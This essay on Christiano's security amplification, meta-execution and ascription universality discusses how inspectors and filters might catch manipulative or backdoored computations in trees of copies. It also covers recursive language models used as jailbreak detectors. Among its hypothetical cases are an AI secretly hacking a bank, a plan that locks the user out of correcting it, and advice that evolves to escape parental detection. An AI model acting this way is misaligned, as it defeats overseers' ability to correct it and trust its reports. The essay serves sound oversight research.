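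Christiano found it hard to imagine a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survived every level of checking should be called an attack. This may be too generous, because Steiner's shared framings look like possible examples. A copy who finds a framing natural in a full transcript will probably find it natural in outline too.

The remaining case is a judgment with no visible parts, such as a person's immediate panic at a thought experiment about simulations and torture. Other copies can't inspect the reaction, but they can vary the details of the question and see whether the reaction changes. They can also treat her panic as one piece of evidence about what to do rather than as the decision.

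Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that he still thought the basic approach to security amplification was plausible, but that "it's now clear that meta-execution on its own can't work". He didn't explain in the note what had made this clear. His main doubt from the beginning had been whether people could evaluate arguments in this abstract way or would have to fall back on reading them. He proposed testing this with human volunteers, for example by choosing a simple idea and checking whether a group could make decisions about hostile texts without any member encountering that idea.

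Christiano also said that, even if the method succeeded, it would remove only weaknesses that came from the human, not those introduced in training. It wouldn't replace inspection either, because somebody would still have to oversee each new model as it learned to imitate the slower group.

### How splitting a question makes it simpler

In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano gave the hope a rough mathematical form. Imagine picking a question by a broad mixture of harmless random methods, and let µ(Q) be the probability that question Q comes up. The complexity of Q is then

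k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 picks has a complexity of 10 bits. Half the time, the method is to pick a question at random and then pick one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. If questions Q₁ to Qₘ all lead to the same sub-question Q′, then

µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + … + µ(Qₘ)) / 2N.

Suppose N is 16 and 1,024 equally likely questions all lead to "When did [a] happen?" Their probabilities sum to 1,024 times the probability of any one of them. Dividing by 32 leaves the sub-question more than 32 times as probable as each question it came from, so it is at least 5 bits simpler. If only ten questions led to it, the formula would guarantee no improvement. Pointers help because they remove details specific to one question, so far more questions lead to "When did [a] happen?" than to "When did the Wall Street crash happen?"

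If the group divides every question complex enough to contain an attack into questions too simple to contain one, no member encounters an attack. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than the simplest attack on one person, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack. Questions too simple to divide have to be safe already.

Christiano thought people could test the simple questions directly. Someone who tries one random question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need fifty years to try 100 million. He suspected that slightly steering the search would turn up attacks ten to a thousand times as often, which would shorten the job to between five years and about three weeks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, quite unsafe assuming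 the same of a number like 10³⁰, and unsure about numbers in between.

Christiano said of his measure of complexity, "There's no way that this is the right definition to use". The calculation is also limited to attacks on individual readers. A document made entirely of pieces that are safe to read could still lead a group of sensible people to a harmful answer.

### Why nobody may edit a message

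In meta-execution, nobody can change a message or an agent once it exists, whereas Ought's design lets people rewrite one another's work. If Hugh asks copy A a question, the system keeps A as she was and gives him a pointer to a second agent, A′, who remembers the exchange. He can send his next question to either. Similarly, a request to sort the list [purple] produces a new list, [black], and leaves [purple] unchanged.

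This could be useful to an inspector. If A′ has read something that frightened her, A is still available and has never seen it. The inspector can show A an outline of what A′ did next and ask whether she approves. The inspector can also question A′ without passing anything A′ writes to the rest of the tree. The original error stays on record.

Correcting a reply in this scheme creates a new tree and keeps the old one. Correcting the fourth-level reply about the bridge surface requires new versions of that reply and the three above it. Both trees share the branch on the price of a new bridge. In the ten-level tree, a correction at the bottom requires at most ten new replies. An edit to Ought's persistent tree takes a similar amount of work, since people must also review the levels above, but the two schemes differ in who receives the change.

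When somebody overwrites a message, everyone with a pointer to it gets the new text. Suppose a note gives the cost of each resurfacing as £400,000, including tax at 20 per cent. An editor changes it to £333,000 because the editor's parent wants prices before tax. In another branch, someone is using the same note to work out what the town will pay, including tax. Her estimate is now £67,000 too low for each resurfacing, though she made no mistake.

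Christiano argues against editing because nobody can say in general when an editor should make a change. Every program with changeable data depends on specific conventions about who may change what and what others expect to find there. The agents in meta-execution have only the conventions they started with, so one set would have to cover every situation. A node that can only reply has to judge what answer would be accurate and helpful, but does not need to know how anyone else uses the data. Christiano saw no comparably simple arrangement in other models of computation, though he invited people to suggest one.

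A correction reaches only the nodes that get a pointer to the new tree. Someone with a pointer to the old reply will still read that the bridge is about to collapse, and the basic scheme doesn't mark that reply as out of date. Asking an identical copy the same question again should also produce the same answer, so the new tree has to start from something different, such as a narrower question or a smaller excerpt.

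Overwriting a message can send the editor's version to everyone who uses it, whether that version is a healthy editor's repair or a corrupt editor's message. If the main worry is that what inspectors read will persuade them, Christiano's choice is probably safer.

### Whether a bureaucracy of honest agents is honest

Long after Christiano's proposal, a reader asked in the comments why people had almost stopped discussing security amplification and meta-execution. Another reader replied that the idea sounded like building "a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents", and that such a bureaucracy wouldn't necessarily behave well.

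Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and critic of Christiano's approach, made the point more fully in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He had asked Christiano what a large collection of small, well-intentioned agents would look like in practice. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules to produce fluent Chinese replies. The whole system may understand Chinese even though none of its parts does. Yudkowsky argued that if the parts' ignorance need not carry over to the whole, their good intentions need not either, without further assumptions.

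In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano used "corrigible" for an agent that is honest, volunteers helpful information and follows instructions. He accepted that a group of corrigible agents could fail to be corrigible, and described two ways this could happen. The group could select for messages that spread well, a problem he hoped further rounds of amplification would control. Innocent steps could also combine into a harmful plan. For example, one node asks "What does the user want?" and gets a description of her values. Another asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the description is slightly wrong, the best plan by that standard may include preventing the user from correcting it.

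His remedy was to change the second question to "Given my best guess about the user's values, what should I do?" A node answering this question can decide to check with the user, and can reject a plan that would remove her ability to intervene. The two questions are easy to confuse. Wei Dai and William Saunders, another researcher in the discussion, both misunderstood what was wrong with the original wording when they first read the example. Christiano wrote that the human would need to know something about which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that being sensible would not be enough.

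Pointers may make this failure harder to notice. An inspector who sees only that [plan] scores highly on [values] has no reason for alarm. The same abstraction that protected her from the frightening paragraph now hides that the plan would lock the user out. She can learn this only by asking what the plan would do to the user's control.

### What a reader of small pieces can't know

A different objection starts from Wei Dai's point that a bilingual person can often translate a French sentence without being able to explain how. She may be able to use that knowledge only when she sees the sentence. If no node sees the whole sentence, the tree can't use most of what she knows.

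Christiano accepted the loss and proposed to keep dividing tasks. The translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the agent might know no French and recommend consulting a dictionary. He called the result an impoverished overseer that could answer only the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still learn what they lacked from books and human experts, but they would then have to decide which sources were safe to use.

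Dai replied that being helpful may itself be a skill of this kind. A person interpreting a request relies on a sense of what the speaker means and would object to, most of which she can't write down. Nodes that see only fragments would take instructions too literally and miss ambiguities. They could try to learn these things from people outside the tree, but large pieces of text might corrupt those people too, and small pieces would leave out what the nodes needed. Dai concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, or at least that it wasn't clear to him how it could be.

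The bridge paragraph has the same difficulty. An experienced engineer who read it whole might sense at once that no engineer had written it, because the tone was wrong or because engineers don't discuss piers and official cover-ups together. The seven readers couldn't notice this because none of them read the whole paragraph.

In the discussion that followed, Dai gave the example of an AI that is told to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, unaware that its user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible only if it kept the hack secret because it expected the user to stop it. He thought ruling out deliberate evasion was more realistic than ruling out every mistake, and he expected a competent system to avoid one this obvious. The distinction is reasonable, but an inspector meant to catch manipulation needs to be competent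 as well as obedient.

Saunders suggested that researchers could do much of the thinking in advance. If all the work rests on a limited core of simple questions, a community of experts could spend years studying them and then train the person who answers them, so that she wouldn't have to find every ambiguity unaided in fifteen minutes. Dai thought this would turn people into "human transistors" that carry out an algorithm, and asked why the experts wouldn't just program a computer to do it.

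Christiano answered that such an algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, but that repeated training could produce a fast approximation. He added that even someone restricted to small inputs can do more than hand-written code. He agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities and errors at the start, but hoped it would get better at this as more copies worked together, which is close to what Dai doubted.

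### Language models that read by reference

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that partly resembles meta-execution, though its purpose is to let models handle inputs far longer than they can read at once. The system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model, or root, initially receives only the text's length, a short opening excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest. It writes code that cuts the text into slices, calls another model on each slice and stores the results in further variables. When the code prints something, the root again receives only a short part of it.

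The team tested GPT-5 on four tasks, with GPT-5-mini answering the smaller calls. CodeQA consists of questions about large collections of software, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a thousand documents. Answers in OOLONG depend on nearly every line of the input, and answers in OOLONG-Pairs depend on nearly every pair of lines. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Text as a variable, no further calls | One level of calls | Three levels of calls |
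|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model, and further calls added little. A coding agent that kept the documents in a file scored 94 on BrowseComp-Plus, slightly above every recursive version. Dividing the work among further models mattered much more on OOLONG-Pairs, where the coding agent scored 4.8. Christiano doubted whether reading in pieces can work at all, and these results are encouraging for tasks that consist of many small judgments.

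More levels could also lower scores. With Qwen3-Coder in place of GPT-5, the CodeQA score fell from 66 without further calls to 44 with three levels. Zhang and colleagues attributed the weaker results at greater depth to the model's frequent programming errors, which recurred in the lower-level calls.

These benchmarks measured accuracy and cost but not resistance to manipulation, and the team described guardrails for such systems as highly underexplored. The design has obvious weaknesses. For example, an attacker who controls the first words of the text can address the root directly, because the root sees the opening excerpt.

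Later versions don't enforce reading by reference either. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), the root can print up to 20,000 characters from each block of code, or roughly 3,000 words, which is more than enough to read the whole bridge paragraph. The model in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) receives only its current sub-problem and returns only the answer to its parent. This limits what the parent reads, but it also recreates the answer-only tree.

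One successor did test security. In *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection*, Shavit (2026) built a detector for jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model break its rules. The detector decodes any disguised passages, cuts the text into overlapping segments and has a model judge each one separately. The root then combines the findings, so it can recognise an attack whose parts are in different segments.

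With GPT-5.2 judging the segments, the detector caught 98 per cent of 400 attacks and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 200 harmless prompts. The attacks imitated AutoDAN, a method that automatically searches for wording that gets past a model's safeguards. GPT-5.2 on its own caught 59.57 per cent. Processing took up to three times as long with the detector. Another model had written the harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rate could differ in ordinary use.

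The comparison with GPT-5.2 on its own is less reliable than it looks. No whole number of attacks out of 400 gives 59.57 per cent, so the baseline was probably tested on a different set. Shavit also reports that the baseline had a false-alarm rate of 1.67 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent, which conflict because 100 per cent precision means no false alarms.

If the two detection rates are nevertheless roughly comparable, someone drawing attacks at random from this collection would need two or three tries to get past GPT-5.2 alone, and about fifty to get past the detector. Christiano wanted this kind of gain, but he was concerned with attackers who search for a weakness, and a program can easily make fifty tries. Shavit left attacks optimised against the detector to future work.

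## Christiano's requirement that the inspector know what the subtree knows

Reading in small pieces may protect an inspector from a text, but it doesn't help her understand it. Suppose a subtree is designing a computer to run a town's water pumps. One page of the transcript specifies a chip that delays certain signals by a few billionths of a second. A node has realised, but not written down, that the delay will let an outsider take over the pumps by sending messages in a particular rhythm. The inspector can read every page and check every sum without finding a mistake, because she doesn't know enough about chips to see that the delay creates a backdoor.

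Christiano therefore put a condition on the inspector instead of the transcript, requiring her to know whatever the subtree knows. He called this property ascription universality and gave a preliminary definition in *Towards formalizing universality*, posted in early 2019. He expected better definitions to follow and chose an awkward name partly to save better names for them. In his definition, the inspector can be any question-answering system, A, including a whole tree of people.

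### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

Someone can easily find out what A believes by asking it. If A replies that there are probably infinitely many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13), that counts as its belief. Asking doesn't work for the computation under inspection, which Christiano calls C, because its answers might be deceptive. In a tree, C might be a subtree, a program that one node ran, or the whole process by which messages compete to reach the top.

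For C, he accepts any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from behaviour. One way is to assume that C is pursuing a goal and work out what it must believe for its actions to make sense. A chess program that keeps giving up a pawn to gain four moves might believe that a pawn is worth only three moves. Another way is to look at how C's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 for a certain number, and would have printed 0 if the number had been composite, then in this sense it knows that the number is prime.

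These methods can lead to different conclusions about what C believes. The chess program's beliefs, for example, depend on whether we interpret it as trying to win or trying to play like a human. Christiano doesn't choose between the methods, so A has to compete with the beliefs C has under every reasonable interpretation. The subtree that designed the pump computer therefore can't hide its knowledge by replying that the design is secure. The delay makes sense as a way to let in someone who knows the rhythm, and under that interpretation the subtree believes that the rhythm works.

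Christiano never defined "reasonable", and he called the word the biggest source of informality in his definition. As a guide, he said that the interpretation must not supply the knowledge itself. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question will agree that Fermat's last theorem is true, but anyone who concludes that the program knows this has supplied the knowledge herself.

A commenter objected that an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what it believes unless it is perfectly rational, so the observer is prescribing beliefs. The definition avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't need one correct interpretation. Christiano was even willing to let an addition program have beliefs about which operations please God. Such beliefs aren't a problem for A, because they give nobody a reason to trust the program over A. He said C is hard to match because of the "actual work"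 that causes its beliefs to be accurate. The objection still matters in borderline cases, because people who can't agree on which readings of the pump design are reasonable can't agree on whether an inspector who missed the backdoor met the requirement.

No fixed A could meet this requirement for every C, because some C will always have more sophisticated beliefs than A. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, and writes A[C] for the version that inspects C. In the idealised case, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical case, A also receives C as a hint, for example by reading its transcript. A can use the transcript to find out what C knows, but the transcript may not be enough.

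### When one set of beliefs dominates another

"A knows more than C" can't mean that A's estimate of every quantity is more accurate. Nothing could pass that test, because even learning a true fact moves some estimates the wrong way. A forecaster who learns that the sky is cloudy will sensibly raise their estimate of the chance of rain, and that estimate will be further from the truth if the day stays dry.

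Christiano instead compares A and C from the viewpoint of a third party, who can be called the judge. Let E stand for her expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for the ones ascribed to C. From her viewpoint, E₁ epistemically dominates E₂ if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ can be almost any fact about what A and C believe. The left side is the judge's estimate of X once she has learned that fact, and the right side is what she then expects A's estimate to be. If the two always agree, nothing she learns about C's beliefs gives her a reason to depart from A's.

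"Nice" excludes properties that are complicated to define or that depend on knowing the estimates with infinite precision. Without a limit like this, questions about A's own answers could produce a paradox. A is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every computation C, on every reasonable reading of what C believes.

To see what the equation requires, suppose the subtree produces 1,000 designs, 50 of which have a working backdoor. An inspector who can't tell the designs apart gives each one a 5 per cent chance of having a backdoor. Her estimates are right on average, but the subtree knows which 50 designs have one.

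| Designs | Working backdoors | Subtree's estimate | First inspector's estimate | Better inspector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | Nearly 100% | 5% | Nearly 100% |
| 950 | 0 | Nearly 0% | 5% | Nearly 0% |

Let X be 1 if a design has a working backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and let Φ be the fact that the subtree is almost certain there is one. Once the judge learns Φ, she expects X to be close to 1, but she still expects the first inspector to say 0.05. The two sides of the equation differ, so the first inspector doesn't dominate the subtree, although the better inspector does, at least on this question.

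In the comments on *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano explained the requirement with the example of a backdoor. If C proposes a computer with a backdoor that will work, A[C] will know about the backdoor. He considered this much stronger than a fixed limit on failures. An inspector who misses one in a hundred backdoors chosen at random might miss every one from a subtree that has studied her blind spots. If A dominates C, learning that C is doing something A can't detect gives the judge no extra reason to expect harm.

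C can still get lucky by acting on an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be true. If a large tree has a million subtrees, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of fooling the inspector, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Christiano responds by treating the million subtrees, and whatever selects among them, as one computation. The inspector must then know what the selection has revealed, which is probably much harder than checking any one subtree.

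### Malign computations made of honest people

Christiano wanted the definition to cover selection partly because memetic selection in a very large group of people could produce systems that one might ascribe beliefs to. A would have to dominate those beliefs too.

A tree could contain such a system without anyone in it meaning harm. In an invented example, a node writes some advice on how to work and asks her children to pass it on with their own sub-questions. The advice wastes time, and a parent who learns of it from a reply often tells the branch to start again without it. People reword the advice as it spreads, and one version happens to include the line "No need to mention this in your reply." Suppose ordinary versions survive each level 60 per cent of the time, and this one 90 per cent of the time. If it starts as 1 per cent of the copies, it will make up 37 per cent of the survivors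 after ten levels and 97 per cent after twenty.

Whoever added the line may only have wanted to save space. But the surviving advice works as if something had figured out how parents detect it, and a reader could reasonably attribute that belief to the process as a whole, even though no single transcript contains it.

Christiano discussed this danger in his January 2019 essay *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. A consequentialist is anything that chooses actions for their effects. Here it would be a computation running on top of the people in the tree. His argument can be stated as five premises.

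1. A very large tree of well-meaning people may come to contain computations that pursue aims of their own.
2. A computation that can do better than luck at corrupting the tree's answer must in some sense know why its attempt would work.
3. A somewhat larger tree that inspects this computation knows whatever it knows.
4. The larger tree will report what it knows when someone asks.
5. The larger tree is not corrupt itself, or at least not on the same occasions.

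If all of this is true, a tree can find and suppress its own malign parts.

The worry about malign computations rests on the size of the tree. Memetic selection among 10¹⁰⁰ people should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, who have aims of their own. But the ten-level tree has only about a billion nodes, so the comparison gives little idea of how large a tree would have to be before the danger began.

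Anything resembling a plan seems to require knowledge of why it would work. It is less clear that Steiner's attractors require such knowledge. A shared way of framing a question can mislead a whole subtree even though no part of it, on any natural reading, believes the framing is misleading. An inspector who knew everything the subtree knew could therefore make the same mistake.

The larger tree's willingness to report follows almost directly from the definition, because what A believes is defined as what it says when someone asks. The requirement therefore depends mostly on the claim that a larger tree knows what a smaller one knows, which nobody has proved. The definition does imply that if A dominates C, a judge who learns both of their estimates should adopt A's, but it is a conjecture that any tree dominates its own parts.

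### A filter that reads but does not rewrite

Christiano's essay turns the argument into a procedure. Before a subtree's answer goes to its parent, a filter receives the subtree's transcript. The filter queries another tree, which has filters of its own, for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript. It then checks whether, given that argument, the transcript is problematic. It runs this check three times and takes a majority vote. If the majority finds the transcript problematic, the parent receives a special symbol instead of an answer.

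The people in the filter also treat the transcript as a document that may be hostile, whereas a parent normally treats a reply as the work of a trusted colleague. In the bridge example, the best argument against the level-four transcript is that its warning doesn't answer the question and rests on no measurements. If that argument succeeded, the node above would learn only that its question had failed.

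The inspector in the persistent tree wrote in "Ten years", but here nobody writes in a replacement answer. A corrupt filter can therefore block a subtree's answer but can't replace it with its own message. However, the filter doesn't repair anything, and like that inspector, it could suppress a true warning.

*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) develops the procedure to analyse the risks of powerful AI systems' outputs. In its central parable, a trusted welfare organisation proposes turning everyone's skin blue because blue skin scores highest on its own measures. A human council thinks of a plausible reason for the proposal and approves it. A filter that used health records and people's writing about their bodies would have flagged the proposal.

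However, the organisation isn't hiding anything. It doesn't know that blue skin is a bad idea, so an inspector who knew only what it knew would also approve. The filter needs outside knowledge here, and Christiano's definition requires some, because the judge can't fully trust A unless A knows everything relevant that she knows. But the filter is still a sketch, and basic terms such as "problematic" have no formal definition.

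The case for the vote depends on how much larger a tree must be to check a computation than to perform it. Suppose a computation goes bad with probability ε, and checking it takes a tree k times as large. If the risk grows in proportion to size, each check fails with probability kε, and the chance that at least two of three independent checks fail is about 3k²ε². If ε is one in 10,000 and k is 10, this is three in a million, about 33 times smaller than ε. If k is 100, it is three in 10,000, so the vote would go wrong three times as often as the computation it was checking.

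This calculation assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one person. Christiano recognised that particular inputs might make failure very likely, and treated this as a harder case. He seems to have hoped that only a small part of a computation could be malign, since honest people carry it out. A small checking tree might then find that part while being too small to run the malign computation itself. This could work against a scheme that needs thousands of nodes, but not against an argument that persuades one person at a time.

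A looser version of the idea is called thought policing. Additional copies read other nodes' research history and transcripts for evidence that someone has stopped answering in good faith, and the system prunes any node where they find it. Like Christiano's filter, which inspired it, thought policing lets nodes read and remove other nodes' work but not rewrite it.

Thought policing is not quite the same as the filter. Doubling up the nodes would roughly double the computation the tree uses, whereas the filter gives a computation of size n to a tree of size kn, three times over. The extra computation is meant to ensure that the inspectors know what the subtree knows, which thought policing as described doesn't require. A single copy reading the chip specification for the water pumps would probably miss the backdoor, as the inspector did.

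As a further safeguard, Saunders suggested having two AI assistants argue in front of a human judge about whether a question is too manipulative for a node to read. This could stop some attacks before they reached anyone in the tree, but the judge would have to learn enough about the question to decide.

The broader hope is that extra computation will help deliberate policing more than it helps corruption that arises by accident. That seems plausible for harmful questions that turn up at random. It seems less plausible for the advice that told people not to mention it, because a larger tree also gives selection more levels to work on.

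### How an inspector might catch up

Christiano gave several examples of how an inspecting tree might learn what a computation knows. Most involve a program that searches for a method that fits past data and then applies the method to new cases.

Suppose the program has searched through records of poker games and found the rule that Bob's eyes twitch when he is bluffing. The transcript of its work on tonight's game contains only the observation that Bob's eyes twitched and the conclusion that he is bluffing. An inspector who sees only this transcript has little reason to accept the conclusion. If she can also see the old records, she can test the rule. Suppose she initially gives it a 1 per cent chance of being true, and expects its predictions to be right 90 per cent of the time if it is true and half the time if it is false. Ten correct predictions in a row are 357 times as likely if the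 rule is true as if it is false, so seeing them raises her estimate to 78 per cent.

A physical model is harder to follow. Suppose a program simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. On a generous reading, the program has many beliefs about them, but its record is just a list of atoms. The inspectors would need a bridging hypothesis to connect the movements of atoms to facts about people. Christiano hoped that finding one wouldn't be much harder than finding the physical model.

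His strangest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers. Each row and each column stands for a possible fact, and the number where they meet represents the chance that both facts are true. If facts i and j together imply fact k, the number for i and j can't exceed the number for i and k. Among the tables that satisfy many such constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant (a single number computed from the whole table) and reads its forecast from one corner.

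If the forecasts keep coming true, the rest of the table probably also contains knowledge, but the rows have no labels. Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated reasoner could probably recover them, because the right labels would explain both why the constraints hold and why the forecasts succeed. He admitted this was "pretty speculative". He worried much less about programs that design other programs by reasoning than about opaque methods that simply work, because an inspector who understood the designing program's reasons would also have grounds for trusting or distrusting what it built.

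The inspectors must also be larger than what they inspect. When a commenter asked how much simpler C had to be, Christiano said he was aiming for a tree with budget kn to dominate one with budget n, where k is a constant greater than 1. He had in mind either idealised trees, in which a perfect optimiser helps the people, or trees that receive advice. In the advice version, the system searches all strings about as long as the description of C, picks the one that a tree rates most informative, and gives it to the tree that answers the question.

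For the water pumps, the best advice might be to send messages in a certain rhythm and see what happens. This advice is much easier to test than to think of. But there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and a computer that checked a trillion every second would need 40 billion years to check them all. A practical inspector has to replace the perfect search with a method that needs less computation, perhaps using C's transcript as a clue. Christiano thought none of the systems he had suggested was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms.

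### The judge's own knowledge

Because the definition depends on the judge's viewpoint, it can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with C. A commenter pointed out that if X is a random number the judge has thought of and told nobody, A can't know it, so the equation fails. The commenter proposed a weaker condition that doesn't require A to know everything the judge knows. It requires only that once the judge has heard A's estimate of X, nothing else about the beliefs of A and C would change her mind about X.

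Christiano replied with an abstract counterexample, which a choice of roads can illustrate. The judge knows that a town has chosen the northern of two routes, but not what either would cost. A knows that the northern route would cost £6 million and the southern one £2 million, but not which the town has chosen. When the judge asks what the chosen route will cost, A says £4 million. If she then learns what A believes the northern route would cost, she changes her estimate to £6 million, so A fails the weaker test too.

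This creates a serious problem for meta-execution, which deprives its readers of the kind of know-how that Dai described. Christiano noted that a tree of such readers can't be universal from the viewpoint of someone who still has that know-how.

Someone equally restricted could judge the tree, but it isn't obvious why anyone else should trust their verdict. Christiano compared the situation to being told that an AI would seem safe to you if you knew little chemistry. He thought you should be fairly happy to hear this, even though the AI might cause a chemical disaster you could have foreseen. He also thought a better definition wouldn't produce such odd statements. The comparison is reassuring if the missing knowledge concerns one subject, but less so if it is a general ability to recognize manipulative writing.

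### A stored table with a malign history

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, described a case in which an inspector could understand everything in front of her and still approve something dangerous. Someone records, for every possible input, the output of a system that deceives its programmers, then replaces the system with a table of those outputs. The table behaves exactly as the system did, but it doesn't think, so it has no hidden reasoning to which an inspector could ascribe beliefs. If she looks only at internal reasoning, she may conclude that the table is honest. Hubinger based part of the post on points made by the researchers Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski.

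Something similar could happen in a consultation tree that stores answers for reuse. Suppose a malign subtree writes 10,000 replies about faults in the town's pumps, and the system keeps the replies but discards the transcripts. A year later, a node reports fault 4,117, and the system returns "Close valve 7", which floods the pumping station. The new transcript contains a question, a lookup and a reply, and none of these steps is deceptive. In iterated amplification, a model trained to imitate a subtree could serve much the same function as the stored replies.

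In a comment on *Nuances with ascription universality*, Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, but that the process that produced it may not be, and that an inspector should be concerned with the process. His definition helps explain why, since dominance depends on how a computation arrives at its beliefs as well as on what they are. A bare table that recommends closing valve 7 gives the judge no more reason to trust it than a wild guess would, so A can easily dominate it. Once the judge knows that a skilled subtree worked out the replies, she has reason to think the subtree knew something about the valve, and A has to know it too.

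The post also proposed that a system is universal if its own stated beliefs contain as much information as any other reading of it. This makes universality a kind of honesty, since a tree that met the condition would disclose whatever its parts knew. Christiano's version compares A with every other sufficiently simple computation. He said the honesty version was probably better in the long run, though harder to use in his arguments. His colleague Geoffrey Irving called a similar property "belief closure".

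Christiano's reply seems right, but it makes inspection much more demanding. A system that saves responses would have to keep the transcripts behind them, and one that allows edits would have to keep the old versions. The size rule also applies to this history, so if a tree of a million nodes wrote the advice about valve 7, an inspector may need more than a million nodes to find out what that tree knew when checking a single line.

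## What inspection costs and catches in a tree of 11,111 nodes

If checking one line can take a larger tree than the one that produced it, checking a whole tree could take far more work than running it. To estimate how much, this section uses an invented tree in which every node above the bottom level consults ten others and there are four levels below the top node, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 nodes. The rates of corruption, detection and persuasion are also assumptions. Experiments with language models provide some detection rates, but nobody has measured any of these figures in a tree of humans, so the results matter less than how they change when the assumptions change.

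### The price of reading everything

Suppose each node works for fifteen minutes and reading a transcript takes five. Running the tree then takes about 2,800 hours, or 1.4 years of full-time work for one person.

If each parent reads the transcripts of her ten children, the tree needs 11,110 readings, one for every node except the top one. At five minutes each, the readings take 926 hours, which adds a third to the work. But a parent would need fifty minutes to read ten transcripts and has only fifteen minutes for everything, so separate inspectors would have to do most of the reading.

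Reading one level down often isn't enough to find the source of an error, which may be much deeper. The table shows what happens if every node reads its whole subtree.

| Level | Nodes | Transcripts each node reads | Readings at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top) | 1 | 11,110 | 11,110 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,110 | 11,100 |
| 3 | 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5 (bottom) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
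| Total | 11,111 | | 43,210 |

Inspection takes about 3,600 hours in total, only a little more than running the tree. But the top node's share is 926 hours, or 23 forty-hour weeks, so she would have to delegate it.

Delegation takes a lot of work if each inspection needs a tree as large as the original. The 11,110 inspections then take 11,110 × 11,111 = 123,443,210 node-tasks, where a node-task is fifteen minutes of one node's work. That is about 15,000 years of full-time work, compared with less than a year and a half for the original tree.

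A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested running fewer nodes by having a trained model answer familiar questions immediately and open a subtree only for unfamiliar ones. If one child in ten needed a subtree, the tree would shrink from 11,111 nodes to 41. The commenter wanted to use the smaller node count to build deeper trees, but it would also leave far fewer transcripts to read. However, the immediate answers would include no reasoning to inspect, and a framing that every copy finds natural would probably count as familiar.

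### Inspectors who need inspectors

Inspectors can go wrong too, so other inspectors might check them, and so on. If each layer of inspection costs a fraction r of the layer below it, the tree and all its inspectors together cost

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

times as much as the tree alone, provided that r is below 1. If r is a third, the total is 1.5 times the original cost. If r is 0.9, it is ten times. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit as people add layers.

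The five-minute readings probably make r a third only for the first layer of inspection. An inspector may record little more than "I found no problem". Checking that verdict requires rereading the original transcript as well as the inspector's notes, which takes at least as long as the first inspection, so r is at least 1 from the second layer on. Ten layers would still be feasible if each reading stayed at five minutes, with a total time a little over four times that of the tree alone, but nobody would check the last layer.

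With full-tree inspections, r is 11,110, and the second layer alone would take about 1.4 trillion node-tasks. r falls below 1 only if inspectors check, on average, fewer than one transcript per tree. If they chose one transcript at random from every two trees, r would be a half and the total number of node-tasks would only double, but any particular corrupt transcript would have a 1 in 22,220 chance of being chosen. So a full-tree inspection makes sense only when a method that takes fewer node-tasks has already picked out a suspicious transcript.

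Christiano's meta-execution includes a budget that would force the regress to stop. The first agent starts with, say, a billion operations, and uses one whenever it views an object or sends a message. An agent that asks a question must give part of its budget to the recipient, who can return whatever is left. Even if each node's whole task took only one operation, a billion would cover one layer of full-tree inspection but not a second.

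An agent that runs out of resources has to reply immediately. Christiano allows it to reply with an error message that explains the overrun and asks for more. Inspectors would need to send that message whenever they run out before finishing, because a reader can't tell from "I found no problem" whether the inspection was complete.

### Errors that every copy misses

Suppose each node has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that the tree contains at least one corrupt node is

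1 − 0.9999¹¹'¹¹¹ ≈ 67 per cent,

and the average number is 1.1. A node that is almost always reliable therefore gives a tree that usually contains corruption somewhere.

Because the readers are copies of one person, they may miss the same corrupt transcripts. Two independent readings that each catch 90 per cent of corrupt transcripts would together miss only 1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of corrupt transcripts deceive every copy, and each reading independently catches 90 per cent of the rest, n readings miss a share of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

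| Readings of each transcript | Missed if readings are independent | Missed if 5% deceive every copy | Trees left with a missed corruption in that case |
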